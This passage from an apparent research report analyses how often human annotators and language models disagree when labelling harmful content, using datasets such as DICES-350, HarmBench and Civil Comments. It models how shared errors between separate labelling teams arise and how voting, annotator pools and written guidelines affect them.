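A simpler model, trained only to predict what share of annotators would rate a comment in the upper part of the scale, did almost as well on hate speech, with a correlation of 0.44. So the models may mostly be detecting how close a comment is to the line between acceptable and hateful. Kennedy and colleagues designed their dataset around a statistical method that makes this idea explicit. Rasch measurement, a form of item-response modeling that psychologists developed for exams, puts the severity of comments and the strictness of annotators on the same scale.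 In its simplest yes-or-no form, the probability q that an annotator calls a comment hateful satisfies

log(q / (1 − q)) = severity of the comment − the annotator's threshold.

When a comment's severity equals the annotator's threshold, q is 50 percent. It is 88 percent two units above the threshold and 98 percent four units above. Two annotators with the same threshold would disagree 50, 21 and 3.5 percent of the time in these three cases. Under this model, the most and least severe comments cause little disagreement, so a dataset's disagreement rate depends heavily on how many borderline comments it contains.

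### Chatbot answers and degrees of harm

DICES-350, the set of 350 chatbot conversations with over a hundred votes each, could test this prediction. Besides expert safety labels, it has harm ratings from in-house raters, who rated just over 40 percent of the conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme. If the Rasch model is right, the crowd should have disagreed most about the debatable ones.

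Aroyo and colleagues report the votes for the whole dataset, but not for each degree of harm. Just over 60 percent of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and 6 percent were "unsure". The individual votes are public, so anyone could work out the missing breakdown.

The totals alone allow a wide range of disagreement rates. At the upper limit, every conversation would have the same 33 percent share of "unsafe" votes, and two annotators would disagree about whether a conversation was unsafe 44 percent of the time. The lower limit comes from the majority labels. If half the expert labels are "unsafe", the published mismatches with the experts imply that the crowd's majority called about 24 percent of the conversations unsafe. Even if every vote on those conversations was "unsafe", another 9 percent of all votes must be "unsafe" votes on conversations that the majority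 accepted. Two annotators disagree at least as often as a vote goes against the majority, so the disagreement rate is between 9 and 44 percent.

The amount of disagreement also varied between groups of annotators. Everyone judged the same conversations, but on two of the three measures that Aroyo and colleagues used, White annotators agreed with one another the most and multiracial annotators the least.

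Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) provide better evidence on degrees of harm in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They gave eight models 726 prompts, half with images, designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators rated the answers on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The 82,256 ratings work out at 12 to 16 per answer. When two annotators disagreed, their ratings were usually one step apart, most often "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Annotators almost never gave the same answer both "not at all harmful" and "extremely harmful" ratings.

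A one-step dispute leads to disagreement about a yes-or-no harm label only if the two ratings fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The most common dispute in this dataset does so if "mildly harmful" counts as harmful, but if the cutoff is between mild and moderate harm, both ratings give the same label. Researchers can therefore get quite different disagreement rates from the same ratings by moving the cutoff.

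*Paved with True Intents* has a similar pattern. Two or more annotators rated each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale, and most of their disagreements were between neighboring levels. But after the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, kappa was only 0.55. If annotators used both labels equally often, this corresponds to disagreement in about 22 percent of pairs of ratings, so many of the one-level disagreements must have been between safe and harmful. The researchers expected this because they had chosen prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified.

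Some recorded disagreements aren't about harm. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which covers the first four of the eight models, annotators most often disagreed about whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply. Such cases made up more than half of all disagreements for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The later figures from Ford and colleagues seem to include these disputes as well:

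| Model that wrote the answers | Ratings of "not at all harmful", including refusals | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 |

Since 89 percent of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were at the lowest level of harm, at least 79 percent of pairs of ratings should agree. Assuming the reported 64 percent exact agreement refers to pairs, it makes sense only if refusals and harmless replies counted as different ratings.

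Which model's output looks hardest to judge also depends on which measure in the table is used. Annotators matched least often on Pixtral 12B, but alpha is much lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5, whose answers were nearly all rated at the bottom of the scale. Van Doren and Ford report a different alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.53, apparently from the same ratings, so the two papers presumably treated the scale or the refusals differently.

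### Comparing kinds of harm

Comparisons between kinds of harm are fairer when the same people judge the same items for each kind. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, using 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing whether models comply with harmful requests. Three annotators and three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same written definitions to judge whether each conversation showed an intention to commit hate speech, harassment or non-violent crime.

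Berlin and Swanda report how often the three labels weren't unanimous. Three yes-or-no labels that aren't unanimous always split 2–1, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. The disagreement rate for a pair is therefore two-thirds of the published figure. An asterisk marks calculated values.

| | Not unanimous, per 1,000 (people) | Conversations out of 392* | Two people disagree* | Two models disagree* |
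|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Harassment | 43 | 17 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 118 | 20% | 5.6% |

Two annotators disagreed about crime 13 times as often as about hate speech. Some of that gap has causes other than difficulty. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so most conversations were probably easy to label as not hate speech. For crime, annotators sometimes filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and mistakenly didn't mark it as non-violent crime too, although the instructions allowed both.

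The models judged each category separately, so they couldn't make this mistake, but they still disagreed about crime six times as often as about hate speech. Berlin and Swanda attribute the difficulty to the breadth of the crime category, which runs from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. That is plausible, but the difference in the models' disagreement rates may also reflect how few of the conversations involved hate speech.

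Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied much subtler harms in *DisaBench*. They put 175 prompts about disability to three models and had two annotators judge each of the 525 answers. All four annotators in the study had personal experience of disability and relevant expertise. The two annotators judging an answer disagreed in 143 cases (27 percent), and kappa averaged 0.31.

Annotators agreed most on stereotyping and on physical harm, such as advising a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. They agreed least on answers that expressed pity for disabled people or glorified them, where kappa was 0.09. Kim and colleagues argue that annotators disagree most where the disability community's own norms are most contested.

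The counts are too small to show convincingly that disagreement varies across harm categories. The highest dispute rate for any category was 33 percent, for denial of human rights and for advice to hide one's disability. The human rights category had only 33 answers, so about 11 were disputed, compared with the 9 expected at the overall rate of 27 percent, and that difference could easily be chance. The overall rate is more reliable, and the disputes had a large effect on the results. A fifth person settled them and judged 57 of the 143 disputed answers harmful, while the original annotators had agreed on only about 67 harmful answers. So nearly half of the final "harmful" labels went to answers that one of the two annotators had considered safe.

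By contrast, the two annotators in *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, labeled 500 prompts as harmful or not and disagreed on only 5.6 percent of them. They agreed that 390 were harmful. Harmful requests may well be easier to recognize than patronizing answers, but this comparison can't establish that because the two studies had different annotators, languages and instructions.

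### How a written definition changes disagreement

Researchers can choose how much to let annotators' opinions affect the labels. Röttger and colleagues (2022), as summarized by Berlin and Swanda, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, researchers want annotators' own beliefs, so disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the one belief set out in the guidelines, and disagreement suggests that the guidelines are unclear or that somebody misapplied them. DICES leans toward the descriptive approach, since Aroyo and colleagues wanted to capture a variety of views on safety, while Berlin and Swanda's approach is firmly prescriptive.

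Language models disagree fairly often when they label harm cases without detailed guidance. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a safety dataset without detailed annotation guidelines. Every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers. The researchers expect people to disagree more, citing earlier evidence that models are more alike in their safety judgments than people are.

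To test the effect of a longer definition, Berlin and Swanda wrote both a one-paragraph definition and a "constitution" of rules, exceptions and worked examples for each category. The harassment constitution is over 300 lines long. Six models then labeled real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset, first with the paragraph and then with the constitution. Berlin and Swanda weighted the results to represent ordinary traffic, in which harmful content is rare.

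GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution. The paper's headline claim that disagreement fell by a factor of up to 57 comes from this case. It is the largest of many reductions, and its size is uncertain because the lower rate has a margin of error of ±0.3. For hate speech, disagreement between the same two models fell from 2.9 to 0.6 per 1,000, about a fivefold reduction.

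Part of the improvement probably comes from models labeling fewer conversations as harassment. The constitution explicitly excludes fiction without a real target and hostility toward the AI, which models had flagged under the paragraph. Under the constitution, as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment. Two models can't disagree on more conversations than they flag between them, so a definition that excludes nearly every conversation will produce little disagreement even if the models apply it inconsistently to the rest.

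A long definition also helps only if annotators can use it. The people who disagreed about crime 20 percent of the time had the full constitution, but Berlin and Swanda argue that it is more than anyone can keep in mind while labeling, so people fall back on intuition. The smallest GPT-5.4 model, Nano, had a related problem. In 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation, typically because it reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed.

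More rules can also create new conflicts. The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements under the constitutions. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that the models had usually relied on different passages of the same document. For example, one model could apply a rule about slurs while another applied an exception for educational content.

Labels can depend more on the definition than on the annotator. When GPT-5.4 labeled the HarmBench conversations under different definitions of non-violent crime, the labels for any two definitions differed on 21 to 59 percent of conversations. Two people working from the same definition differed on 20 percent. For hate speech, the labels for any two definitions differed on at most 2 percent.

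None of this shows that the agreed labels are right. A clear definition can still fail to cover what its author meant to prohibit, and then everyone who follows it will make the same mistake. In the invented example of the 100 harmful comments, two teams disagree on about 3.2 of the ten veiled insults and both miss 6.4. Suppose the platform now adds a badly written rule that remarks phrased as compliments are never harassment. Both teams follow it and label all ten insults harmless. Their disagreement falls to zero, but the number both miss rises from 6.4 to 10.

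A good rule that described such insults and called them harassment would also bring disagreement to zero, while eliminating the shared mistakes.

Berlin and Swanda's method for improving their definitions wouldn't catch the bad rule. They find conversations on which models disagree, trace each disagreement to an unclear passage, and have a person approve a revision. When a passage clearly states the wrong rule, the models agree, so the passage isn't revised. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies to reduce the risk of shared bias, and they report that labels match experts' decisions more closely with the constitutions than with shorter definitions. That is useful evidence of accuracy, but experts who apply the same written rules would repeat any mistake in them.

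### Which differences come from the cases

The results are easier to compare when converted to the probability that two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no label. As before, an asterisk marks a calculated figure.

| Items | How the researchers chose them | Two annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, hate speech | Benchmark with no hate speech category | 1.5%* |
| HarmBench, harassment | Same conversations | 2.9%* |
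| SalamahBench | Safety prompts, mostly harmful | 5.6% |
| Wikipedia Detox | Full dataset | Mostly under 10%* |
| HarmBench, non-violent crime | Same conversations as above | 20%* |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Prompts that a safety filter got wrong | About 22%* |
| DisaBench | Answers to prompts about disability | 27% |
| DICES-350 | Attempts to provoke a chatbot | 9–44%* |
| Civil Comments | Comments with ten or more votes | Mostly 32–48%* |

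These figures don't rank harms by difficulty. The datasets near the bottom mostly contain items that researchers selected for being contentious or that received extra votes. The three HarmBench rows are the only ones in which the same people judged the same items with equally detailed instructions. The contrast between Civil Comments and Wikipedia can't be separated from the effect of the ten-vote filter. In the Kumar dataset, 85 percent of comments received differing ratings, largely because the scale had five points. The 57-fold reduction on WildChat comes from the instructions, since the conversations stayed the same.

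Three findings are harder to explain unless cases really differ in how much disagreement they produce. In Civil Comments, comments with ten or more votes have a far higher share of toxic votes than the rest of the dataset. Models can partly predict disagreement from the text of comments they haven't seen. People and models also disagreed much more about crime than about hate speech in the same conversations, but hate speech is rare in HarmBench, so the size of that gap is unreliable.

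These findings show that disagreement varies with the content, but they don't reliably show by how much. Measuring that reliably would require the same annotators to judge many items of each kind under one set of instructions, with the items chosen without regard to earlier votes. DICES-350 meets some of these conditions, but even a full breakdown of its votes would cover only attempts to provoke a chatbot.

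## What the spread of difficulty implies for two labeling teams

Nobody has reliably measured how difficulty varies across harm cases, so this section uses an invented population of items to show how that variation affects two labeling teams. Suppose that 90 percent of the items are easy (θ = 0.05), 8 percent are hard (θ = 0.3), and 2 percent are misleading (θ = 0.7). The misleading items could be veiled insults that most readers take at face value. A randomly chosen annotator mislabels 8.3 percent of the items, and two annotators both mislabel 1.9 percent of them.

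### From annotators to teams

When a team of m annotators votes, it gets item x wrong with probability h(θ(x); m), the formula that Eckhardt and Lee derived for a majority of programs. This value is the item's difficulty for a team. If two such teams come from the same pool of annotators and work separately, they both get the item wrong with probability h². Averaging over the items in use gives

P(both teams wrong) = average of h² = (team's mean error rate)² + Var(h).

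This is the Eckhardt–Lee formula again, with teams in place of programs. For teams of five, it gives these results:

| Items | Share of items | One annotator wrong | One team wrong | Both teams wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 8% | 30% | 16% | 2.7% |
| Misleading | 2% | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Voting cuts the error rate from 8.3 percent for a single annotator to 3.1 percent for a team, but the rate at which two teams are both wrong on the same item is 1.6 percent, only slightly below the 1.9 percent for two single annotators. If the two teams' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 percent of items, a seventeenth of the actual rate. When one team is wrong, the other is also wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for two single annotators.

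More than half of a single annotator's errors are slips on easy items, because there are so many easy items. A five-member team's vote removes nearly all of these slips, since three members would have to slip on the same item. On a misleading item, most people arrive at the wrong reading, so voting makes that reading more likely to win. Misleading items make up 2 percent of the population but account for 54 percent of a team's errors and 87 percent of the errors that two teams share.

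Suppose a supervisor sends the 2.9 percent of items on which the teams disagree to an expert who always labels them correctly. That would leave 16 items in every 1,000 mislabeled, about half as many as one team mislabels. A supervisor who assumed the teams' errors were independent would expect only one.

### Why larger teams don't help

Adding members makes each team more accurate, but it also makes the two teams more alike.

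| Size of each team | One team wrong | Both teams wrong | Ratio to independence prediction | Second team wrong if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.9% | 2.8 | 23% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 10 | 41% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 17 | 52% |
| 11 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 29 | 71% |
| 21 | 2.2% | 1.9% | 41 | 88% |
| Very large | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50 | 100% |

Two very large teams get every easy and hard item right and every misleading item wrong. They share slightly more errors than two single annotators do, because a single annotator sometimes recognizes a veiled insult and a very large team never does.

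Votes among language models can run into the same problem. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) concerns human crowds, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of them, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model beat the vote with 90.5 percent, but the vote may still have beaten a typical model.

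Calculations of how many votes an item needs can miss this limit. *Minority Reports* (2025), which studies image labeling, looks for the smallest number of votes that keeps the risk of a wrong majority below a chosen level. In simulations, its method skipped 35 percent of the repeat labels and still had an F1 score of 0.997. But the reference labels were majority votes, so an image that most people misread would count as correctly labeled. In the invented population, no number of votes would bring the true error rate below 2 percent.

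### How much depends on the misleading items

If the misleading 2 percent of items were easy instead, a single annotator's error rate would fall only from 8.3 to 7.0 percent, but two teams of five would both be wrong on 0.21 percent of items instead of 1.6 percent. Larger teams would now help too, and two teams of 21 would both be wrong on about 6 items in 100,000. Although rare, coincident errors would still be 11 to 13 times as common as independence predicts, because nearly all the remaining errors would fall on the hard items.

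A forecast for two teams depends heavily on a few items that barely affect the figures for single annotators. A beta curve with the same 8.3 percent error rate and 1.9 percent rate of coincident errors predicts that a team of five will be wrong on 3.2 percent of items, close to the true 3.1 percent. But it predicts that two teams will both be wrong on only 0.95 percent, when the true figure is 1.6 percent. A researcher who checked the curve against one team's results would find a close match, even though the curve underestimates the shared errors by 40 percent.

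Eckhardt and Lee doubted that the single correlation used in an earlier model could capture programs' tendency to fail together, which varies from input to input. For two teams of five, the rate of coincident errors depends on the averages of powers of θ up to θ¹⁰, so estimating it without assuming a shape for the difficulty function takes at least ten votes per item.

### Missed harm and false alarms

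A team can mislabel a harmful item as harmless or a harmless item as harmful. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, discusses the same distinction for a nuclear plant's protection system, which can fail to shut the plant down or shut it down needlessly. The thesis counts only the failures to shut down, since those can be catastrophic. Missed harm might also matter more for a filter meant to catch threats of violence, while false alarms might matter more for a platform worried about removing legitimate posts.

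Suppose 10 percent of the invented items are harmful. These include all the misleading items, half of the hard ones, and enough easy ones, such as open threats, to make up the rest. The table below shows missed harm as a percentage of harmful items and false alarms as a percentage of harmless ones.

| | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator wrong | 28% | 6.1% |
| One team of five wrong | 23% | 0.8% |
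| Both teams wrong | 15% | 0.12% |
| Ratio to independence prediction | 2.8 | 17 |
| Second team wrong if the first is | 65% | 14% |

Voting cuts false alarms by a factor of seven but reduces missed harm by only about a sixth. Both teams miss the same 15 percent of harmful items, and these make up 93 percent of the errors they share. The ratio for missed harm is lower only because each team misses so many harmful items on its own.

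If a platform acts when either team labels an item harmful, it misses 15 percent of the harm and wrongly flags 1.6 percent of harmless items. If it acts only when both do, it wrongly flags only 0.12 percent of harmless items but misses 32 percent of the harm.

Lowering the number of votes needed within each team helps more than adding annotators. If two "harmful" votes out of five are enough, the share of harmful items that both teams miss falls from 15 to 5.6 percent, but each team's false alarm rate rises from 0.8 to 4.3 percent. Even very large teams can't avoid this tradeoff. Counting votes can't separate a veiled insult from a hard but harmless item, because about 30 percent of annotators call each one harmful.

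More elaborate ways of combining votes can help when annotators make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The Dawid–Skene method uses the votes to estimate how often each annotator misses positives and raises false alarms, then weights each vote accordingly. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, and found that Dawid–Skene labels were 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate than majority votes. In its standard form, though, the method assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every item of a given class, so it cannot represent items that mislead nearly everyone. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which simulated annotators scoring AI systems, found that hard items raised the error of all three methods it tested, including Dawid–Skene.

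### Teams from different pools

If the second team comes from a different pool of annotators, the covariance of the two teams' difficulty functions, hA and hB, replaces Var(h). Suppose pool A is the original pool, which takes veiled insults at face value. Pool B recognizes the insults but misreads another 2 percent of items, such as friendly teasing in a dialect its members don't speak. Pool A finds that teasing easy to label. Both pools find the same 8 percent of items hard, and their overall error rates are equal.

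| Two teams of five | One team wrong | Both teams wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both from pool A | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| One from each pool | 3.1% | 0.22% |
| Each team mixes the two pools | 2.5% | 0.52% |

Using one team from each pool cuts coincident errors by a factor of seven, although neither team is any more accurate. Coincident errors are still about twice as common as they would be if the teams' errors were independent, because the same 8 percent of items are hard for both pools. The covariance would become negative only if the pools also found different items hard.

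A second pool therefore lowers the covariance only if it does better on the items that the first pool tends to get wrong. A pool that was only more careful with easy items would make almost no difference. Recruiting in another country or age group helps only if the new annotators read the misleading items differently. They don't have to be experts. If pool B had the same difficulties as pool A but missed veiled insults 40 percent of the time instead of 70, coincident errors would fall by more than half, to 0.74 percent. Voting magnifies the improvement because the insults move from above θ = 0.5 to below it.

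The last row of the table shows what happens if each member of both teams is equally likely to come from either pool. Each team makes fewer errors, because people who see the insult can outvote those who don't. But the teams share more of the remaining errors, because they are now alike. Mixing the pools is better if a platform will use only one team's labels. If an expert will settle every disagreement, only the shared errors will remain, so it is better to keep the pools separate.

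Mixing annotator pools within a team could also make its majority vote less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues note that a majority vote of three programs written by different methods can be less reliable than a vote of three written by one method, even when the methods have equal error rates. They add that project managers seldom know which inputs each method handles well. Similarly, someone hiring annotators is unlikely to know in advance which harms each pool will overlook.

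### When the assumptions fail

All of these results assume that each team is drawn at random from its pool, its members vote separately, the teams have no contact, and nobody decides items for both teams. The next table shows how breaking these assumptions changes the results for two teams of five labeling the original invented items.

| | One team wrong | Both teams wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 3.1% | 1.6% |
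| Both teams come from one recruiter | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Each team has its own recruiter | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Members copy their team's first voter | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| One team copies the other on one item in ten | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Shared reviewer, no better than the annotators | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Shared reviewer who is always right | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Shared guidance note, right four times in five | 2.1% | 0.7% |
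| Separate guidance notes, equally reliable | 2.1% | 0.4% |

In the two recruiter rows, workers are not drawn at random. Half the recruiters supply workers whose chance of erring on hard and misleading items is 20 percentage points above average, and the other half supply workers whose chance is 20 points below. If both teams come from the same recruiter, they are either both weak or both strong on those items, and coincident errors rise to 2.2 percent. If each team's recruiter is chosen separately, the teams still make more errors than before, but coincident errors do not rise.

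The model still holds for two teams with a shared background if θ describes those particular teams. In Salako's example, the teams are programmers who had a similar education. Once the manager has chosen them, their difficulty functions include any blind spots from that education. If θ is instead an average over many teams the manager might have chosen, the common education is an additional source of shared failures. Similarly, a difficulty function estimated from the general public can underestimate the errors shared by two teams from one crowdsourcing site.

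If the members of a team are more alike than the pool, combining their votes helps less. In the extreme case, everyone copies the first voter, and the team performs like a single annotator. Each team then makes far more errors, and the rate at which both teams mislabel the same case rises from 1.6 to 1.9 percent. However, the ratio of that rate to the rate predicted for independent errors falls from 17 to 2.8.

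If one team copies the other's label on one item in ten, neither team's error rate changes, but the share of items that both teams mislabel rises to 1.8 percent. Contact between the teams could instead reduce these shared errors if they exchanged reasons and usually adopted the label with the better argument.

A shared reviewer is less obvious than copying but can do more damage. Suppose each team sends its 3–2 splits to the same senior reviewer. If the reviewer is only as accurate as the annotators, neither team's error rate changes, because the majority in a 3–2 split on item x is already wrong with probability θ(x). But the teams now get the same answer whenever they both split on an item, which raises coincident errors from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. A reviewer who is always right would reduce them to 0.6 percent, leaving only errors on items where at least four members of each team were wrong,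 which the reviewer never sees.

### Guidance that reaches both teams

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the covariance formula to cover anything uncertain that affects both teams, such as a clarification of the instructions. In terms of labeling teams, their result is

P(both teams wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong) + Cov(hA, hB) + C.

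For each item, the covariance between the two teams' chances of error measures how far those chances rise and fall together as the shared influence varies. C is the average of this covariance over all items. If nothing uncertain affects both teams, C is zero.

In the last two rows of the table, each team receives a note on how to label the misleading items. Each note has a four-in-five chance of being right. A correct note lowers the items' θ from 0.7 to 0.3, while a wrong one makes everyone who receives it mislabel them. If both teams receive the same note, both are wrong on 0.7 percent of all items. If a different person writes each team's note, the figure is 0.4 percent.

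Salako and Strigini proved that this kind of separation never increases the average rate of coincident errors when the teams work in the same way. With one shared note, the rate on each item is the average of h² over the possible notes. With separate notes, it is the square of the average of h, which is never larger. When the teams work in different ways, separation still helps if the shared influence makes both better or both worse, as a change in the deadline probably would.

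The proof compares shared guidance with separate guidance of the same quality, so it doesn't show that giving no guidance is better. Without any note, both teams mislabel the same 1.6 percent of items, more than twice the rate with a shared note that is sometimes wrong. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing faced a similar choice with the 777 airliner. It decided against separately written software because separating the teams would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

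A manager could try to make the two teams err on different items. Suppose one labeling guide is clear about veiled insults but vague about quoted slurs, and another is the reverse. A team mislabels 20 percent of the items its guide explains clearly and 80 percent of those it explains vaguely. If the manager flips a coin to choose one guide for both teams, both will mislabel 34 percent of these items on average. With a separate coin flip for each team, the figure is 25 percent. If the teams always get different guides, it is 16 percent. Salako and Strigini suggest something similar for software, where a manager lets two teams choose their algorithms but requires the choices to differ. This works only if the guides have different weaknesses, and a single guide that was clear about both kinds of item would be better still.

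### From shared label errors to shared classifier failures

Two safety classifiers, each trained on one team's labels, won't necessarily fail on the items that both teams mislabeled. A classifier learns from many examples, so it can still classify an occasional mislabeled item correctly if similar items have the right label.

A classifier might recognize each kind of item and give it the label most common in the training data. If it is trained on the labels of a team of five, which gets 84 percent of the misleading items wrong, it will get all of them wrong. So will a classifier trained on the other team's labels, which means the two classifiers are both wrong on every misleading item, while the two teams were both wrong on only 70 percent of them. On hard items, each team is wrong only 16 percent of the time, so both classifiers learn the correct label and the shared errors disappear. Overall,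 the classifiers are both wrong on 2.0 percent of items, compared with 1.6 percent for the teams. This is the same result as making the teams very large, because each classifier in effect takes a majority vote over all of its team's labels for each kind of item.

Real classifiers can't sort items this neatly. The simulation in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* assumes that when people find an item hard to label, the features a classifier uses to tell classes apart are also more ambiguous. If that is true of harm cases, two classifiers could both fail on a hard item even if both teams labeled it correctly. But classifiers with different designs could also fail on different items. The simulation measured classifiers' accuracy but not whether two classifiers failed on the same items, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

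The rate at which two teams mislabel the same items is a poor guide to how often their classifiers will fail together. A hundred shared errors may do no harm if they are scattered among correctly labeled items of the same kind. But if both teams label a hundred veiled insults harmless, both classifiers could learn to let such insults through.

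## Measured overlap between separate teams, human and model

The invented teams shared most of their mistakes when they came from one pool of annotators, and far fewer when they came from pools that misread different items. Which result is closer to reality depends on whether separate groups find the same harm cases hard. Researchers have several times had separate groups label the same items, but often to find out whether one group is stricter than another. A difference in strictness doesn't show that the groups find different items hard, since one group may call 20 percent of comments toxic and another 30 percent while both struggle with the same comments.

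### Do different groups object to the same comments?

Goyal and colleagues (2022) gave the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments to three groups of annotators: LGBTQ people, African Americans and a control group from the general US population. Each group cast five votes on every comment. The LGBTQ and African American groups judged the comments more toxic than the control group did. Dutta and colleagues later compared the groups' labels comment by comment.

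They used a measure from Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*. Cross-replication reliability, or xRR, is a version of Cohen's kappa calculated only from pairs of annotators who belong to different groups. It comes out low whenever individuals disagree a lot, even if both groups would divide in the same way over every comment. Wong and colleagues therefore adjust it for the agreement within each group:

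normalized xRR = xRR / √(IRR_A × IRR_B),

where IRR, or inter-rater reliability, is a kappa-like score for annotators in the same group. The result approximates the correlation between the two groups' average scores on each item, which for yes-or-no labels are their vote shares. Strictness still has some influence. If one group calls 20 percent of items harmful and the other 40 percent, the formula gives at most 0.89, even when their vote shares are perfectly correlated.

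| Groups compared | xRR | Normalized xRR |
|---|---|---|
| Control and African American | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Control and LGBTQ | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| African American and LGBTQ | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Original 2017 annotators and control | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Original 2017 annotators and African American | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Original 2017 annotators and LGBTQ | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Two annotators from different groups in Goyal's study agree only slightly more often than chance, but so do two from the same group. After correcting for this low within-group agreement, the vote shares of the three groups are strongly correlated. The original 2017 Civil Comments annotators match all three groups less closely. How a project recruits and instructs annotators may therefore matter more than which of these communities they belong to.

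Dutta and colleagues also had two pools of experienced annotators, ten people in all, label 50 comments. Both pools correlated more strongly with the 2017 annotators (0.73 and 0.85) than with the control group (0.19 and 0.42). The two pools' correlation with each other was 1.07, which is impossible for a true correlation and shows how imprecise these figures are with 50 comments.

The correlation between two groups' vote shares doesn't measure how many mistakes they share. Suppose two groups label 100 comments, each unanimous on every comment. Both call the same 40 comments harmful, each calls 5 more harmful that the other calls harmless, and both call the remaining 50 harmless. Their vote shares have a correlation of 0.80. If the 50 comments that both call harmless really are harmless and the rest are harmful, each group misses 5 harmful comments and they share no mistakes. If 10 of those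 50 are veiled insults that both groups missed, they share 10 mistakes, and the correlation is still 0.80.

### Shared mistakes in DICES-350

DICES-350 has expert labels, so it can be used to roughly calculate the mistakes that two groups of people share. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared demographic groups among the 104 DICES-350 annotators. Agreement between men and women was low (xRR of 0.175), but so was agreement among men (0.187) and among women (0.160). The normalized score works out at 1.01, so the two groups are interchangeable on this measure.

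Prabhakaran and colleagues also took each group's most common label for each conversation. These group labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 between the 47 men and the 57 women. Taking the most common label in groups this large cancels out most individual differences.

Calculating from published figures, we estimate that the men and the women in the crowd both chose the label that the experts rejected on at least about 24 percent of conversations. An alpha of 0.80 between the men's and women's labels means that they disagree a fifth as often as they would by chance. With two labels, chance disagreement can't exceed 50 percent, so the men's and women's labels differ on at most about 10 percent of conversations. (This ignores the rare cases where "unsure" might have won.) When men and women favor the same label, so does the crowd as a whole. The crowd contradicts the experts on 34 percent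 of conversations, and subtracting the 10 percent where men and women might differ leaves 24 percent.

The overlap is more than twice what independence predicts, for any disagreement rate below 10 percent. At an error rate of 34 percent, the ratio can't exceed 2.9, so the overlap is close to its maximum. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this for very large teams drawn from one pool. But the men and women had the same recruiters and instructions, so their overlap is weak evidence about teams assembled by different organizations. Some of the overlap may also reflect the experts' stricter standard rather than mistakes.

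Not every group matched the rest as closely. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each racial or ethnic group's most common label with that of everyone else:

| Group | Annotators | Alpha with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | 0.80 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.75 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.74 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.59 |
| White | 25 | 0.55 |

Small groups have noisier majorities, so the researchers randomly shuffled the demographic labels among annotators to find the scores expected by chance. Only the White annotators' score was significantly lower than expected. White men in particular preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Strictness does affect teams here, because a group that is slightly more lenient than another can reach the opposite majority on every closely divided conversation, even if both groups rank the conversations from mild to severe in the same order.

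### Annotators in different countries

Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, a set of 4,554 social media posts rated for offensiveness by annotators from eight world regions. Agreement among North American annotators was 1.3 times their agreement with annotators from other regions, and the ratio for sub-Saharan Africans was 1.4. D3 had hardly any such gap between men and women.

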